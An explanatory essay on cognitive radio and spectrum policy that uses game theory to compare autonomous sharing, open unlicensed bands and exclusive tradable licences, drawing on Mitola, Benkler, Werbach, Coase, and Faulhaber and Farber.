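# Cognitive radio as a multi-agent game: autonomous or regulated use of the spectrum

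## Radio interference, spectrum licences and the elements of game theory

A cognitive radio observes its surroundings and chooses its own frequency, power and timing. Engineers, economists and regulators disagree about how much freedom to allow it. Some would let these radios decide for themselves how to share frequencies, some would give each frequency band to a single licence holder, and some would require every radio to request permission from a central coordinator before transmitting.

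The argument is best documented in the United States, where two agencies manage the radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that carries broadcasting, mobile telephony and satellite links. Congress created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1934 to manage all use outside the federal government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Federal Communications Commission's Spectrum Auction Authority* (2026). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration manages the federal government's own use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Spectrum*.

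### Interference and the data rate

A receiver picks up everything on its frequency at once. Along with the signal it needs come noise, much of it from heat in its own electronics, and some power from any other transmitter close enough to reach it. Unless the receiver can untangle the unwanted signal, that signal acts as more noise. The highest data rate the link can carry is then

data rate = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal / (noise + interference))

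where bandwidth is the width of the band in hertz and the other three quantities are powers at the receiver.

If a channel 20 megahertz wide has one unit of noise and 15 units of signal, the link carries 80 megabits per second, because the base-2 logarithm of 16 is 4. When a neighbour switches on and four units of its power reach the receiver, the ratio of signal to noise plus interference drops from 15 to 3, the logarithm from 4 to 2, and the rate to 40 megabits per second. The first transmitter can raise its rate to about 56 megabits per second by doubling its power, but this also doubles the interference at the neighbour's receiver.

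Etkin, Parekh and Tse (2007), in *Spectrum Sharing for Unlicensed Bands*, used a version of this formula that sums the rate over frequencies to study independent wireless systems in one band. Treating interference as noise is a simplification. A more advanced receiver could decode the interfering signal and subtract it, but that takes computing power and a good estimate of the path between the interfering transmitter and the receiver, and real devices often have neither. Etkin and colleagues also stress that interference need not be mutual. Even if two Wi-Fi systems transmit with equal power, only one may suffer much interference, because its receiver is next to the other system's transmitter while the other receiver is far from the first system's transmitter.

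### Ways of assigning spectrum

The oldest remedy for interference is administrative assignment, or command and control. *Impact of Cognitive Radio on Future Management of Spectrum* (Nekovee, 2009) describes how regulators divide the spectrum into fixed blocks separated by empty strips and license each block to a particular service. The licence sets rigid limits on the power a holder may transmit and the power that may leak into neighbouring blocks.

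A tradable exclusive licence prevents interference by giving its holder the right to be the only transmitter in a given band and area, but it lets the holder choose the technology and sell or lease the right. The economist Ronald Coase made the classic case for a market in such rights in 1959. Exclusive licensing remains central to US policy. In the 2025 budget law, Congress ordered the FCC to auction, within four years, at least 200 megahertz of federally held spectrum for full-power commercial licensed use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Spectrum Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law*.

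In an unlicensed band, any certified device may transmit without individual permission if it obeys technical limits, but it has no protection from interference by other devices. In *Sharing Spectrum through Spectrum Policy Reform and Cognitive Radio*, Peha credits this model with the spread of Wi-Fi and cordless phones, but identifies a weakness in that nothing limits how many devices may operate in one place. Regulators usually respond by keeping power low. They are still writing rules for such bands. *Federal Communications Commission* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, concerns a major new rule on unlicensed use of the 6 GHz band.

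Secondary access lets new users transmit in a band where an incumbent has priority. Zhao and Sadler distinguish two forms in *Dynamic Spectrum Access*. In an underlay, secondary users transmit signals so weak, and spread over so wide a band, that the incumbent's receivers cannot distinguish them from noise. In an overlay, they may use more power, but only at times and places the incumbent leaves empty. Empty television channels are the standard example, and their number varies greatly by location. Nekovee cites estimates that a radio with a range of up to 10 kilometres could find about 50 free channels (300 megahertz) in Buffalo, but at most four in New York City.

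The duty to avoid harming the incumbent is imprecise. Peha observes that every transmission causes some interference and that, at the edge of a television station's coverage, the slightest addition spoils the picture for somebody. Engineers cannot settle on technical grounds whether the station may lose a tenth of its coverage area or a thousandth.

Regulators do not have to pick one model for the whole spectrum, and the current disagreement is over which model to use for which bands. In 2002, an FCC task force advised a mix with more exclusive use, more open sharing and less command and control, as InternetNews' *Task Force Calls for Modernized Spectrum Policy* reported. A July 2026 brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) still argues for a mix of licences for wide-area networks, unlicensed bands for Wi-Fi and other short-range uses, and dynamic sharing where a band's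 existing users cannot all move out.

Under the traditional arrangement, a right to transmit lasts for years, whether or not its holder has anything to send. Dynamic spectrum access is any scheme that assigns the right as conditions change. Zhao and Sadler start from the FCC task force's measurements, which found much of the most valuable spectrum idle at any given time and place, and conclude that the shortage comes from policy and not from a physical lack of frequencies. Dynamic access is compatible with exclusive rights. The European project DRiVE, for example, proposed reassigning exclusive bands among services by region and time of day. But data traffic comes in bursts, and Zhao and Sadler note that even quick reassignment of exclusive rights leaves spectrum unused between them.

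### Mitola's cognitive radio

The engineer Joseph Mitola coined the term cognitive radio in 1998 and developed the idea in a doctoral dissertation at the Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden. Mitola (2000), in *Cognitive Radio*, used the term for the point at which handheld devices and their networks have enough information about radio to infer a user's needs from the situation. They could then supply the radio resources and services to meet those needs, which is a more ambitious goal than finding free channels. A cognitive radio is built on a software radio, in which a program can change the frequency and type of signal.

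Mitola organised the device around a loop. The device observes by reading incoming messages, radio broadcasts and sensors for things like location and light. It then orients itself by ranking its observations in order of urgency. A power failure triggers an action at once, loss of the network makes the device look for other channels, and an ordinary incoming message goes on to the planning stage, where the device generates alternatives. It then decides among them, for instance whether to alert the user now or hold the message until a meeting ends, and acts. The device learns throughout the loop by comparing results with expectations.

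One of Mitola's examples shows why that last part is hard. A radio learns that reception near a football stadium is poor and uses a low data rate there. Renovation then changes how the stadium reflects signals. The radio will never detect that the high rate now works, because it has stopped trying it. The network could inform the radio, but only if a small share of its subscribers keep trying the higher rate.

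Mitola ranked such abilities on nine levels, from 0, a pre-programmed radio, to 8, a radio that proposes new protocols and negotiates them with others. The prototype ran only in a simulated environment, but the dissertation included a concrete plan for sharing called spectrum pooling, in which holders of spectrum rent it to one another for periods as short as a second. A radio using rented spectrum would pause for 5 milliseconds in every 25 to listen for the band's original user, and leave if it heard one. These pauses would take up about a fifth of the airtime. Pausing less often would waste less airtime but make the original user wait longer, perhaps 250 milliseconds.

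Regulators adopted a less demanding definition. Nekovee reports that the FCC defines a cognitive radio as one that can change its transmitter settings through interaction with its environment. Nekovee would also require learning, and so excludes ordinary Wi-Fi, which listens before it transmits but follows a fixed procedure. More important for the dispute, Mitola's later book *Cognitive Radio Architecture* adds that the radio makes its decisions on behalf of the user, and not necessarily of the network.

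### Sensing, asking and negotiating

People use the name "cognitive radio" for at least three designs, which get their information in different ways. The FCC added to the confusion in 2004, when it considered allowing new devices in television bands. It listed several ways to protect viewers but used the name only for the one that relies on sensing.

A sensing radio listens for other transmitters to determine for itself whether a channel is free. The incumbent doesn't have to help or change its equipment, so the method depends entirely on how well the radio detects other signals.

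A radio that relies on a database determines its position, usually by satellite navigation, and looks up which frequencies it may use there. It may be unable to sense other transmitters. The risks then come from errors in the records or the position, and Peha adds that the device must stop transmitting if its copy of the database is too old. A database may list only where the incumbents are, whereas a central coordinator sets the frequencies and powers each radio may use. The US runs its shared band at 3.5 GHz with such a coordinator.

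In negotiation, a radio exchanges messages with its neighbours or the licence holder, each with its own interests, and what it may do depends on what they agree to. According to Peha, a licence holder that knows about a secondary user can guarantee it a quality of service and charge for it, which is impossible if the licence holder is unaware of the user. However, every device must support a common protocol, and negotiation adds delay and complexity. A radio might also send false messages, for example by telling its neighbours that the incumbent has returned and then taking the channel when they leave.

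### Terms from game theory

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks* (Hoang, Lu and colleagues, 2015) surveys how radio engineers use it. A *player* is anyone or anything that makes a choice. Etkin and colleagues treat a transmitter and its receiver together as one player. A *strategy* is a player's plan of action, such as how much power to put on each frequency. The *payoff* is the number the player tries to maximize, here usually its data rate. Engineers call a radio selfish when its maker has programmed it to raise its own payoff and ignore everyone else's.

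A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two home routers can each use channel A or B, and interfere badly if they use the same one. If one uses A and the other B, neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. The reverse arrangement is also an equilibrium, so the routers need some convention for selecting one of the two. Some games have no equilibrium in definite choices. For example, if a jammer gains by matching a radio's channel and the radio gains by avoiding the jammer, one of them can always gain by switching.

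An equilibrium also need not be good for any of the players. The *price of anarchy* is the best achievable total payoff divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. If a group of radios could carry a total of 150 megabits per second but carries only 60 at its worst equilibrium, the price of anarchy is 2.5. A value of 1 means that selfish behaviour does not reduce the total payoff at equilibrium.

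In a *repeated game* the players meet in the same game many times, so that today's choice can bring reward or punishment later. How much that matters depends on the *discount factor*, a number δ between 0 and 1 that gives the value of the next round relative to this one. A player's overall payoff is

(1 − δ) × (R₀ + δR₁ + δ²R₂ + …)

where R₀ is the data rate in the current round, R₁ the rate in the next, and so on. The factor in front keeps the scale sensible: a steady 40 megabits per second comes out as 40. With δ at 0.9, a megabit ten rounds away counts for about a third of a megabit now. Hoang and colleagues give a second reading, in which the player is perfectly patient but the game has a chance of 1 − δ of ending after each round. Routers in adjoining flats have a δ near 1 on this reading. A phone in a passing car does not.

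A *self-enforcing rule* is a sharing rule that every player has an incentive to follow, even without an outside authority to enforce it. Etkin and colleagues point out that any such rule must be an equilibrium, since otherwise some player would gain by breaking it.

### Why a shared band is a game

An engineer who controlled every transmitter in a band could choose all the power levels together to maximise an overall score. Etkin and colleagues solve this optimisation problem first. Someone has to choose the score before the best power levels can be computed. When a strong system shares a band with a weak one, maximising the total data rate leaves the weak system with very little. Maximising the sum of the logarithms of the rates gives the weak system a better share but lowers the total. The approach suits a single operator's network, or systems that must all follow the same standard.

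In an unlicensed band, each radio sets its own power, which counts as interference in the denominator of its neighbours' formula. If the neighbours never adjusted their power, a radio could measure their interference once and choose its best response. But cognitive neighbours also measure interference and respond to the radio's choice, so its earlier measurement becomes outdated. This is why Hoang and colleagues set aside the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of decisions made step by step in an uncertain environment, which includes only one decision-maker and so cannot represent another that responds to it.

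In the 1990s the FCC opened an unlicensed band in which every device had to listen before it transmitted. Peha and colleagues used game theory to show that a device could, in some circumstances, improve its own performance by transmitting for longer than it needed to. A neighbouring device's best response was to extend its own transmissions considerably further. All the devices can end up with poor service as this escalates, even though each one obeys the listening rule.

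The same technology can produce different games, depending on who owns the radios. US police and fire services have long drawn channels from a common pool, and Peha found relatively few complaints of anyone taking too much. The same few agencies deal with each other repeatedly, and each has an interest in the others' success. Mobile phone companies would also gain from a pool, since their demand often peaks at different times. But a company might transmit needlessly to keep spectrum from its rivals, and it has little reason to pay for extra masts when the spectrum those masts save goes to everyone.

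Radios can still act strategically under a central coordinator. To compute a good allocation, the coordinator needs information about how strongly each transmitter reaches each receiver, and much of it has to come from the radios themselves. Etkin and colleagues, whose systems exchange such measurements directly, warn that a selfish system may gain by reporting false ones. Their protocol therefore needs tests and punishments to make truthful reporting the better strategy.

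## The case for letting radios share spectrum on their own

People who want radios to share spectrum on their own accept that a shared band is a game. They argue that good equipment makes the game easy enough to play without an owner or coordinator, and that owners and coordinators have greater drawbacks than most people recognize. Legal scholars developed much of this argument in the 1990s and early 2000s, when the FCC had recently begun to auction licences and some economists wanted it to go further by making spectrum private property.

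### Interference depends on equipment

Benkler (1998), in *Overcoming Agoraphobia*, began with how radio engineers had always dealt with interference. They gave one transmitter a narrow channel and let it drown out any other signal there. The number of usable channels is then the total width of the spectrum divided by the combined width of one channel and the empty strip beside it. This method causes much of the scarcity of spectrum. Licensing and private ownership both assume this method and differ only over who chooses the one transmitter.

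Engineers had other methods by then. In spread spectrum, a transmitter uses a code to spread a weak signal across a wide band. A receiver that knows the code can recover the signal, while other receivers pick it up as a little extra noise. In packet switching, devices send data in short bursts and leave the channel free between them. Armies had used such jam-resistant techniques since the Second World War, and cheap processors were bringing them into consumer products.

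Benkler (2012) points out in *Open Wireless vs. Licensed Spectrum* that when a thousand transmitters use one frequency, each receiver has a harder time working out who sent what, but the waves don't destroy each other. The scarce resources are therefore computation and the electric power to run it, and computation keeps getting cheaper. Benkler's best example is reflected signals. Newer Wi-Fi and 4G equipment has several antennas at each end and uses reflections as extra information, which raises the data rate. On old television sets, reflections caused ghost images, because a signal arrived once directly and again after bouncing off a building. Thomas Hazlett and Evan Leo, who favour property rights in spectrum, had cited these images as proof that no receiver, however intelligent, can undo interference, a claim the newer equipment contradicts.

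The example answers Hazlett and Leo well, but it covers an easy case, because the reflections come from the transmitter the receiver is trying to hear and the receiver knows the form of that signal. A signal from an unrelated transmitter is harder to remove, for the reasons that led Etkin and colleagues to treat it as noise. Better equipment reduces the interference term in the data-rate formula but does not eliminate it.

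### The cost of negotiating each use

In a market for spectrum, whoever values a frequency most can buy it, but each purchase requires finding the owner, agreeing on a price and paying. Benkler pointed out in 1998 that, with the new techniques, a user might need exclusive use of a piece of spectrum for only 10 milliseconds and over only 50 yards. A one-minute call contains 6,000 such periods, too many for users to negotiate or a regulator to assign one by one.

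Benkler developed the point in a 2002 article, *Some Economics of Wireless Communications*, and the 2012 article summarises it with an example of two pairs of users. Whether a message from A to B interferes with one between X and Y depends on the equipment of all four users and on the buildings around them. This can change within a minute, for instance if A drives out of a neighbourhood full of relays that help carry the signal. Only a message that would block another one needs a price. To identify such messages, the devices must exchange the same information they would need to share spectrum without a market. A market then adds the cost of setting prices and collecting payments.

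More exact property rights make this worse, because each dimension added to the definition of a right is one more thing for the parties to negotiate. The most sophisticated definition Benkler found, by the engineer Robert Matheson, describes a right by frequency, time, latitude, longitude, height and the two angles from which a signal arrives.

Benkler also observes that mobile phone companies don't use prices to decide which calls go through. When a cell is full, calls drop or wait. The auction selects the company, whose engineers then manage the band. This is a fair criticism of the idea that auctions create a market in spectrum use, but it also reveals a gap in Benkler's argument. A company that manages its own large block avoids the negotiations too, so the cost of negotiating is a much stronger argument against constant trading than against exclusive licences.

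An early case shows the savings that open access could bring. The school district of Belen, New Mexico, linked eight schools with unlicensed radios for $108,000. A wired network would have cost $8,000 for equipment plus $84,000 a year for service, so the radios paid for themselves in the 15th month. Their permitted power was too low to reach the nearest internet connection, 30 miles away, so the district had to rent a slow telephone line for that link. The case compares radio with wire, not unlicensed radio with licensed radio, and it comes from a place where few others wanted the frequencies.

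### Werbach's supercommons

Werbach's *Supercommons* (2003) built a legal scheme on Benkler's claim that there is no such thing as spectrum, only people using equipment. Frequency is a property of a wave, so a right in a band of frequencies makes about as much sense as a right in part of the musical scale. Governments actually grant permission to operate certain transmitters in certain ways. Coase had made the same observation, but used it to argue for a market in those permissions.

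Werbach's alternative uses the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between rights and privileges. A right imposes a duty on other people, while a privilege only allows its holder to act. A television licence is a right because everyone else must stay off the channel. Wi-Fi users have only a privilege, since their neighbours are equally free to transmit. Werbach would extend this privilege to almost the whole spectrum. Anyone could transmit anywhere, at any time and in any way, but would be liable for placing an excessive burden on others. Courts would settle disputes under tort law, which covers accidents and nuisances, and "safe harbours" would shield some conduct from liability.

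The newcomer would not always be liable for interference. Suppose a phone company's customers lose calls whenever they pass a new wireless link on a neighbouring frequency. One can blame the link's operator or the phone company, which chose receivers that cannot tell the two signals apart. The company has no reason to buy better receivers if the law always protects it, and its cheap ones keep other users out of nearby frequencies. In an open band, by contrast, a maker that sells receivers prone to interference loses customers.

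Werbach proposed to phase this in and exclude some bands. Radio astronomy bands would stay closed, and military and public safety bands might also stay closed at first. The first devices might have to sense and avoid other users, be insured, and shut off on remote command.

The scheme relies heavily on courts, which are poorly suited to handling some kinds of interference. Werbach describes ultra-wideband devices, which work as an underlay across a very wide range of frequencies. A single device does no noticeable harm, but many together can raise the noise level for a mobile network, and it isn't clear whom the network's operator should sue. The same difficulty arises with a device that interferes for a few milliseconds and moves on.

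### Wi-Fi and the value nobody could forecast

Defenders of property rights reply that if open bands are so useful, somebody will buy a band and open it. Werbach answers that the buyer would have to bid before knowing what the band was worth. A phone company can estimate its subscribers, fees and costs before an auction, but the value of an open band comes from products that many manufacturers have yet to invent. By 2003 several licences were flexible enough to allow a buyer to open a band, but no company had proposed doing so.

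Werbach cites the 2.4 GHz band as evidence. People called it the "junk" band because it was so full of emissions from microwave ovens, cordless phones and baby monitors. Benkler dates the crucial decision to 1985, when the FCC allowed unlicensed spread-spectrum devices to transmit at up to one watt in this band and two others. Few companies expected to make money from it, so the rules passed without serious lobbying. The first Wi-Fi standard followed in 1999, and by 2003, according to Werbach, annual equipment sales had reached $2 billion. Bidders in a 1985 auction would have had to estimate the value of Wi-Fi 14 years before its first standard.

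Wi-Fi also survived predictions that its popularity would congest it. In 2001 Hazlett called the band a "mess", with makers of Wi-Fi and of a rival system, HomeRF, fighting over the rules. HomeRF then failed in the market, and standards bodies worked out changes that helped Wi-Fi coexist with Bluetooth, the short-range system used by headsets and similar devices. The FCC had to write some of those changes into its rules, so the radios did not solve the problem entirely by themselves. Wi-Fi's top speed rose from 2 megabits per second in 1998 to 1.3 gigabits per second in 2012. By then, Benkler reports, Wi-Fi carried about 40 per cent of the data going to handheld devices and 92 per cent of the data going to tablets. When the iPhone overloaded AT&T's licensed network, the company moved traffic to Wi-Fi.

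This history is strong evidence that nobody can predict the value of an open band, but weaker evidence that open access would beat licences in other bands. As Werbach acknowledges, the ovens and phones had already made 2.4 GHz nearly worthless to an exclusive licensee, so the FCC gave up almost nothing by opening it. It would give up more by opening a band that phone companies want. Open access has also failed. In 1993 the FCC set aside 20 megahertz for unlicensed personal communications, under much stricter technical rules, and the service was never widely adopted. Benkler concludes that open bands need few rules and should not be limited to a single purpose.

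Networks that connect electricity meters and grid equipment offer a better comparison. The United States has an open band 26 megahertz wide just above 900 MHz, with fairly generous power limits. Benkler found that American utilities relied mostly on wireless links, and that three-quarters of these systems used unlicensed networks in which devices relay each other's messages. Europe had very little open spectrum at such low frequencies, and its utilities used few wireless links, almost all on licensed mobile networks. Other differences between the two markets may have contributed, but both had access to the technology. Economists have used models to try to answer the separate question of whether consumers gain overall from unlicensed spectrum.

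### How much spectrum is idle

If much of the licensed spectrum is idle, letting other radios use it seems to harm nobody. Werbach cites a Shared Spectrum Company survey that found two-thirds of the most desirable frequencies available for sharing at peak hours in a dense city. *Use It or Share It* (2020), published by New America, a think tank that has long campaigned for shared access, describes most federal and commercial bands as "grossly underutilized".

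Such figures depend on how the researchers define "in use". *Automated Spectrum Sensing and Analysis Framework* (2026) divides the spectrum into 5-megahertz channels and sweeps them repeatedly. A channel counts as occupied during a sweep if the power at any point inside it exceeds a threshold taken from Wi-Fi, −72 dBm (about 60 trillionths of a watt) per 20 megahertz. Occupancy in the busiest range sometimes exceeded 90 per cent. Three other ranges had a median occupancy below 5 per cent and never reached 40 per cent, and three more had a median below 1 per cent.

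The definition can both overstate and understate use. One narrow signal makes a whole 5-megahertz channel count as busy. But the threshold is roughly 800 times the unavoidable thermal noise in a 20-megahertz band, so a weak signal that a good receiver could easily use may count as silence.

Occupancy also varies by place, as the earlier comparison of television channels in Buffalo and New York showed. *Wireless Spectrum in Rural Farmlands* (2024) reports measurements from sensors near a base station on a research farm. Three federal bands, used for purposes such as aircraft telemetry and ship navigation, were rarely active. Television, the usual example of idle spectrum, was the busiest band, with 47 per cent of its channels occupied. The paper uses these results to criticise uniform national rights, since use differs across the country. That is a good argument for local access, but it also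 means that a figure from one farm or city can't be applied to the whole nation. Even the US government knew little about how much the military used some of its radar bands until NTIA, the government's spectrum agency, spent two years measuring them.

More fundamentally, these surveys detect transmitters, whereas interference happens at receivers. *Spectrum Occupancy Measurements National Radio Astronomy Observatory (NRAO)* (McHenry and Steadman, 2005) reports two days of measurements at Green Bank, West Virginia. The telescopes there only receive, so an occupancy survey cannot detect their use of a band. A new transmitter in an apparently unused channel could ruin an observation, which is why Werbach exempts radio astronomy.

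Television sets are silent too. Nekovee gives a simple formula for how far a new radio must stay from the edge of a station's coverage area if it uses the station's channel:

distance ≥ coverage radius × (β × radio's power / station's power)^(1/α)

Here β is the minimum ratio of the television signal's strength to the unwanted signal's strength at the receiver, and α describes how quickly signals fade with distance. For a 100,000-watt station that covers a radius of 60 kilometres and a one-watt radio, with β = 100 and α = 3, the expression in brackets is one thousandth. Its cube root is one tenth, so the radio must stay 6 kilometres outside the coverage area. A survey taken in that 6-kilometre ring might well find the channel empty.

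Some bands are so quiet that even large corrections to the occupancy figures would leave room for more users. But the share of a band measured as idle is only an upper limit on what newcomers could use safely, and the true amount may be far smaller in bands with listening receivers.

### Norms built into devices

Even where the spectrum has room, something has to stop each radio from taking too much. Werbach expects manufacturers to provide most of this restraint. They have a reason not to sell devices that drown out nearby radios, because an escalation like the one Peha studied would make the band useless, and nobody would buy the equipment.

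That reasoning works well for a manufacturer with a large market share, which loses future sales if the band fails. It works less well for a small manufacturer, whose customers get the full benefit of a louder device while the interference mostly harms its competitors' customers.

Cremene and Dumitrescu (2012), in *Emergence of Techno-social Norms in Cognitive Radio Environments*, propose simulating games between radios to find good rules of behaviour, then programming those rules into the devices as "techno-social norms". Social norms among people depend on identity and repeated contact, but users of unlicensed bands are anonymous and may never meet again. Regulators would have less to enforce because restraint would be built into the radios.

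In their main example, two radios choose how many of 24 channels to use. Each channel costs a radio 3 units to operate, and becomes less useful as the total number in use rises. A radio's payoff is

(24 − total channels in use) × own channels − 3 × own channels

At the Nash equilibrium, each radio takes 7 channels and receives a payoff of 49. If each took 5.25 channels, which is possible because the model allows fractions, each would receive about 55. Taking 5 whole channels each also gives 55. Since both radios do better when they use fewer channels, Cremene and Dumitrescu suggest the lower number as a norm.

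By the same formula, if one radio keeps to 5.25 channels, the other does best by taking 7.875. This raises its payoff from 55 to 62 and lowers the cooperative radio's to about 41. The norm therefore has to be built in, because it is not self-enforcing in a single encounter. It lasts only as long as owners and manufacturers cannot profit from changing the software, and an authority is still needed to certify that new devices contain it.

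The model suggests that a built-in norm is most valuable in a crowded band, where radios also have a considerable incentive to break it. With two radios, the price of anarchy is only 1.125, so selfish behaviour wastes little. With ten radios and the same payoffs, it is about 3. Later sections consider whether selfish radios can cooperate without such a norm.

### Abolishing licences or opening more bands

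Supporters of open access differ over how much of the licensing system they would keep. The strong version of their position would abolish licences on the grounds that technology has made them unnecessary. In *Spectrum Abundance* (2003), a critique of the movement, Benjamin says that several leading commentators believe technology has solved the interference problem. The technology writer George Gilder came closest to the strong version. Werbach describes Gilder as believing that spectrum has infinite capacity, but declines to base policy on that prediction.

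Nekovee suggests that fixed bands might disappear in the long run. Radios would then negotiate, trade and cooperate for their users under a minimal set of rules, much as pedestrians find their way through a busy street without marked lanes. Werbach's universal privilege to transmit is the most radical of the legal proposals, though Werbach would still keep some exclusive rights and try them alongside open bands.

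Most supporters hold the moderate version, which asks for more unlicensed bands and more secondary access. In 1998 Benkler thought it at least uncertain whether open access or private ownership would be more efficient, and recommended keeping the choice open. He wanted the FCC to limit its auctions, stop designing the rules for unlicensed devices around the needs of existing licensees, and warn buyers not to count on renewal. He argued that a regulator can hardly take back exclusive rights once companies have paid for them and built networks on them. Open bands are also hard to take back, since millions of people may own devices that use them. Werbach admits this, but thinks that a failed open band would have few users left to object.

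By 2012 Benkler wanted open access to be the norm, with licences for special cases such as fast-moving users. Benkler denied that any scholar on this side of the debate wanted to abolish all regulation, and cited Stuart Buck, who wanted the FCC to enforce sharing rules when it certifies devices. New America also takes this moderate position. Wi-Fi is much better evidence for the moderate version than for the strong one, because it developed under power limits, certification and a common standard.

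*From Open RAN to Open Spectrum* (2026) also objects to idle spectrum, but proposes that a software controller allocate it, rather than the radios themselves. The paper estimates that radars for locating objects transmit about 1 per cent of the time across some 400 megahertz, which is equivalent to 4 megahertz in constant use. It suggests that regulators could limit this product of bandwidth and time instead of assigning fixed bands, so that a service could use a wide band briefly or a narrow one for longer. The controller would allocate the idle moments to other users or, where a radar's schedule is too rigid for that, separate the users by frequency or location.

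## The case for exclusive licences

Open access works best where spectrum is idle. In a busy band, some users have to give way, and supporters of exclusive rights argue that a market is better than the radios or a regulator at deciding which ones. Their founding text is Coase's article *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959).

### Interference as a conflict between two uses

According to Essential Scholars (2023), which publishes introductions to economists' work, Coase's goal was to get the most value out of the spectrum, with interference as a constraint to manage. When two uses conflict, what matters is which is worth more. A regulator who sees interference only as harm that one station does to another might try to keep it as low as possible, but a ban on all transmission would achieve that, and nobody would want one.

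Suppose a radio station and a taxi firm want the same frequency in one town, and neither can be understood if both transmit. The frequency is worth $100,000 a year to the station and $150,000 to the taxi firm. If the station owns it, the taxi firm can offer $120,000 a year for it and both come out ahead. If the taxi firm owns it, the station would not offer enough to buy it. The taxi firm ends up with the frequency either way, and the initial assignment affects only whether it pays the station. If $20,000 a year spent on better antennas would let both transmit, the frequency would yield $230,000 a year after that expense, so they would gain by sharing the cost, whoever owned the frequency. Economists call this result the Coase theorem. Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, trace its first statement to the 1959 article.

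The result depends on low bargaining costs. Moving the frequency from the station to the taxi firm adds $50,000 a year. If finding the owner, drafting a contract and checking compliance cost $60,000 a year, the deal is not worth making and the less valuable use continues. The parties must also know exactly what the right includes and be able to detect a breach. Benkler's example of a user who needs a frequency for 10 milliseconds challenges the assumption that bargaining costs are low.

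Coase's argument allowed for bargaining costs. *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2010) presents it as a comparison between two ways of limiting conflicts, restrictions set by governments and prices set by owners. The better method is the one that leaves the larger net benefit, and Coase expected that to be prices. His prediction depends on costs, so it could be right for mobile phone networks but wrong for garage door openers.

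In an interview quoted in Reason's *Happy 100th Birthday, Ronald Coase* (2010), Coase also says the chaos of early American radio arose because "people didn't have well-defined property rights". According to Faulhaber and Farber's *Spectrum Management* (2002), the first station to use a frequency in the early 1920s in effect owned it, and the Commerce Department and several courts supported such claims. The department stopped supporting them in 1926, after two unfavourable rulings. New stations moved onto the frequencies of popular ones, and in 1927 Congress responded by creating a federal licensing agency. The timing fits Coase's explanation, but it doesn't show that ownership works better than licensing, because either would have kept the newcomers off if enforced.

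### Tradable rights and administrative assignment

Congress chose administrative assignment, a system that most writers on both sides of the current dispute reject. The FCC decided which service each band was for and chose the licence holder after a hearing at which rival applicants argued their merits. Faulhaber and Farber compare this system to Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, which also distributed scarce resources by decree and under pressure from powerful lobbies.

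Advocates of exclusive licences use UHF television as their main example. In the 1950s the FCC set aside 330 megahertz for it, almost three times the 120 megahertz it later auctioned for a new generation of mobile phones. Few people watched UHF stations over the air, and the stations could not use their frequencies for anything else. They still had a reason to keep them, because cable companies had to carry any local station that broadcast over the air. A station with hardly any over-the-air viewers could reach many homes by cable as long as it kept its transmitter running.

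For a frequency to move to a more valuable use, its licence holder must be free to change the use as well as to sell the licence. By 1985, Benjamin notes, most broadcast licences had already been sold at least once, usually for a good price. But whoever bought a television licence still had to run a television station. Nextel, once free to change the use, built a mobile phone service on frequencies the FCC had originally assigned to taxi dispatchers.

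Faulhaber and Farber reject the description of the old system as private property, which supporters of open access sometimes use when they contrast its record with Wi-Fi's. An idle UHF channel is strong evidence against assignment by decree, but little evidence against a right that the station could have sold to a phone company.

### Rationing in an open band

Benjamin points out that the FCC rations even "open access" spectrum, through certification and power limits. The relay networks that Benkler and others hoped for would need still more control. Their devices must transmit at low power and pass on each other's messages, so somebody has to write a protocol and exclude devices that do not follow it. Benjamin therefore treats public and private control as the only options in the dispute.

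Hazlett, who favours exclusive rights in almost all spectrum, has long argued that a commons does not escape government allocation. The contrast Hazlett and colleagues find in Coase helps explain why. A power limit restricts use, so the government still controls an unlicensed band even though no official chooses its users. The limit is usually the same in an empty desert as in a block of flats, and nobody can buy an exception. If someone had owned the band, the school district in Belen could at least have asked what a stronger signal would cost.

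This argument also has limits, because governments write the rules for owned spectrum too. Faulhaber and Farber expect the technical limits in existing licences to become the boundaries of the new property rights, but neighbouring owners can later pay each other to move a boundary. Rationing by rule can also work well. They report a consensus in the industry and at the FCC that certification had generally controlled interference from unlicensed devices.

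Whether a company or a government would control a band better depends on their incentives. Benjamin argues that a company that owns a band profits from a better network and can update its protocol or change its prices without a public proceeding, but may also want a monopoly. A government has no such motive, but its procedures are slow and companies lobby it for rules that favour their own products. Benjamin concludes that private control is better on balance. The failure of the 1993 band for unlicensed personal communications supports the point about government rules, while the success of Wi-Fi suggests that a regulator can avoid much of the problem by making fewer decisions.

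### Would owners open their own bands?

Benkler objected to ownership partly because he thought nobody could assemble enough small parcels of spectrum to build an open relay network. Benjamin's answer is to sell the spectrum in large blocks, whose owners could each choose a protocol and admit any device that follows it. If these networks are as good as their supporters believe, customers will pay for them and owners will build them.

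Faulhaber and Farber suggest ways to pay for such a network. An owner could open a "park" in the spectrum and charge users a monthly or one-time fee. A manufacturer of relay devices might buy a block and open it to sell more equipment. Governments, charities and neighbourhood cooperatives could do the same, much as they maintain parks on land.

Werbach observes that by 2003 no company had proposed to open a licensed band. This counts against these predictions, but not decisively, because licences flexible enough to allow it were recent. Benjamin's stronger argument concerns what happens if relay networks disappoint. A private owner could put its block of spectrum to another use, and its shareholders would bear the loss. Werbach admits that a government that had opened the same block would find it harder to change course.

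Large blocks avoid one problem but worsen another, the concentration of ownership. The wider each block is, the fewer owners a city can have, and an owner that already sells phone service has little reason to host a cheap rival to it. Benjamin acknowledges the danger of concentrated private power but considers it the lesser danger. Faulhaber and Farber want parcels large enough to be useful and small enough to prevent any company from dominating the market, but they don't say what size that is.

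### Ownership with an easement

Faulhaber and Farber, who had recently served as the FCC's chief economist and chief technologist, also proposed a way to have ownership and open access in the same band. In their abstract, they call the choice between a market and a commons a "false dichotomy".

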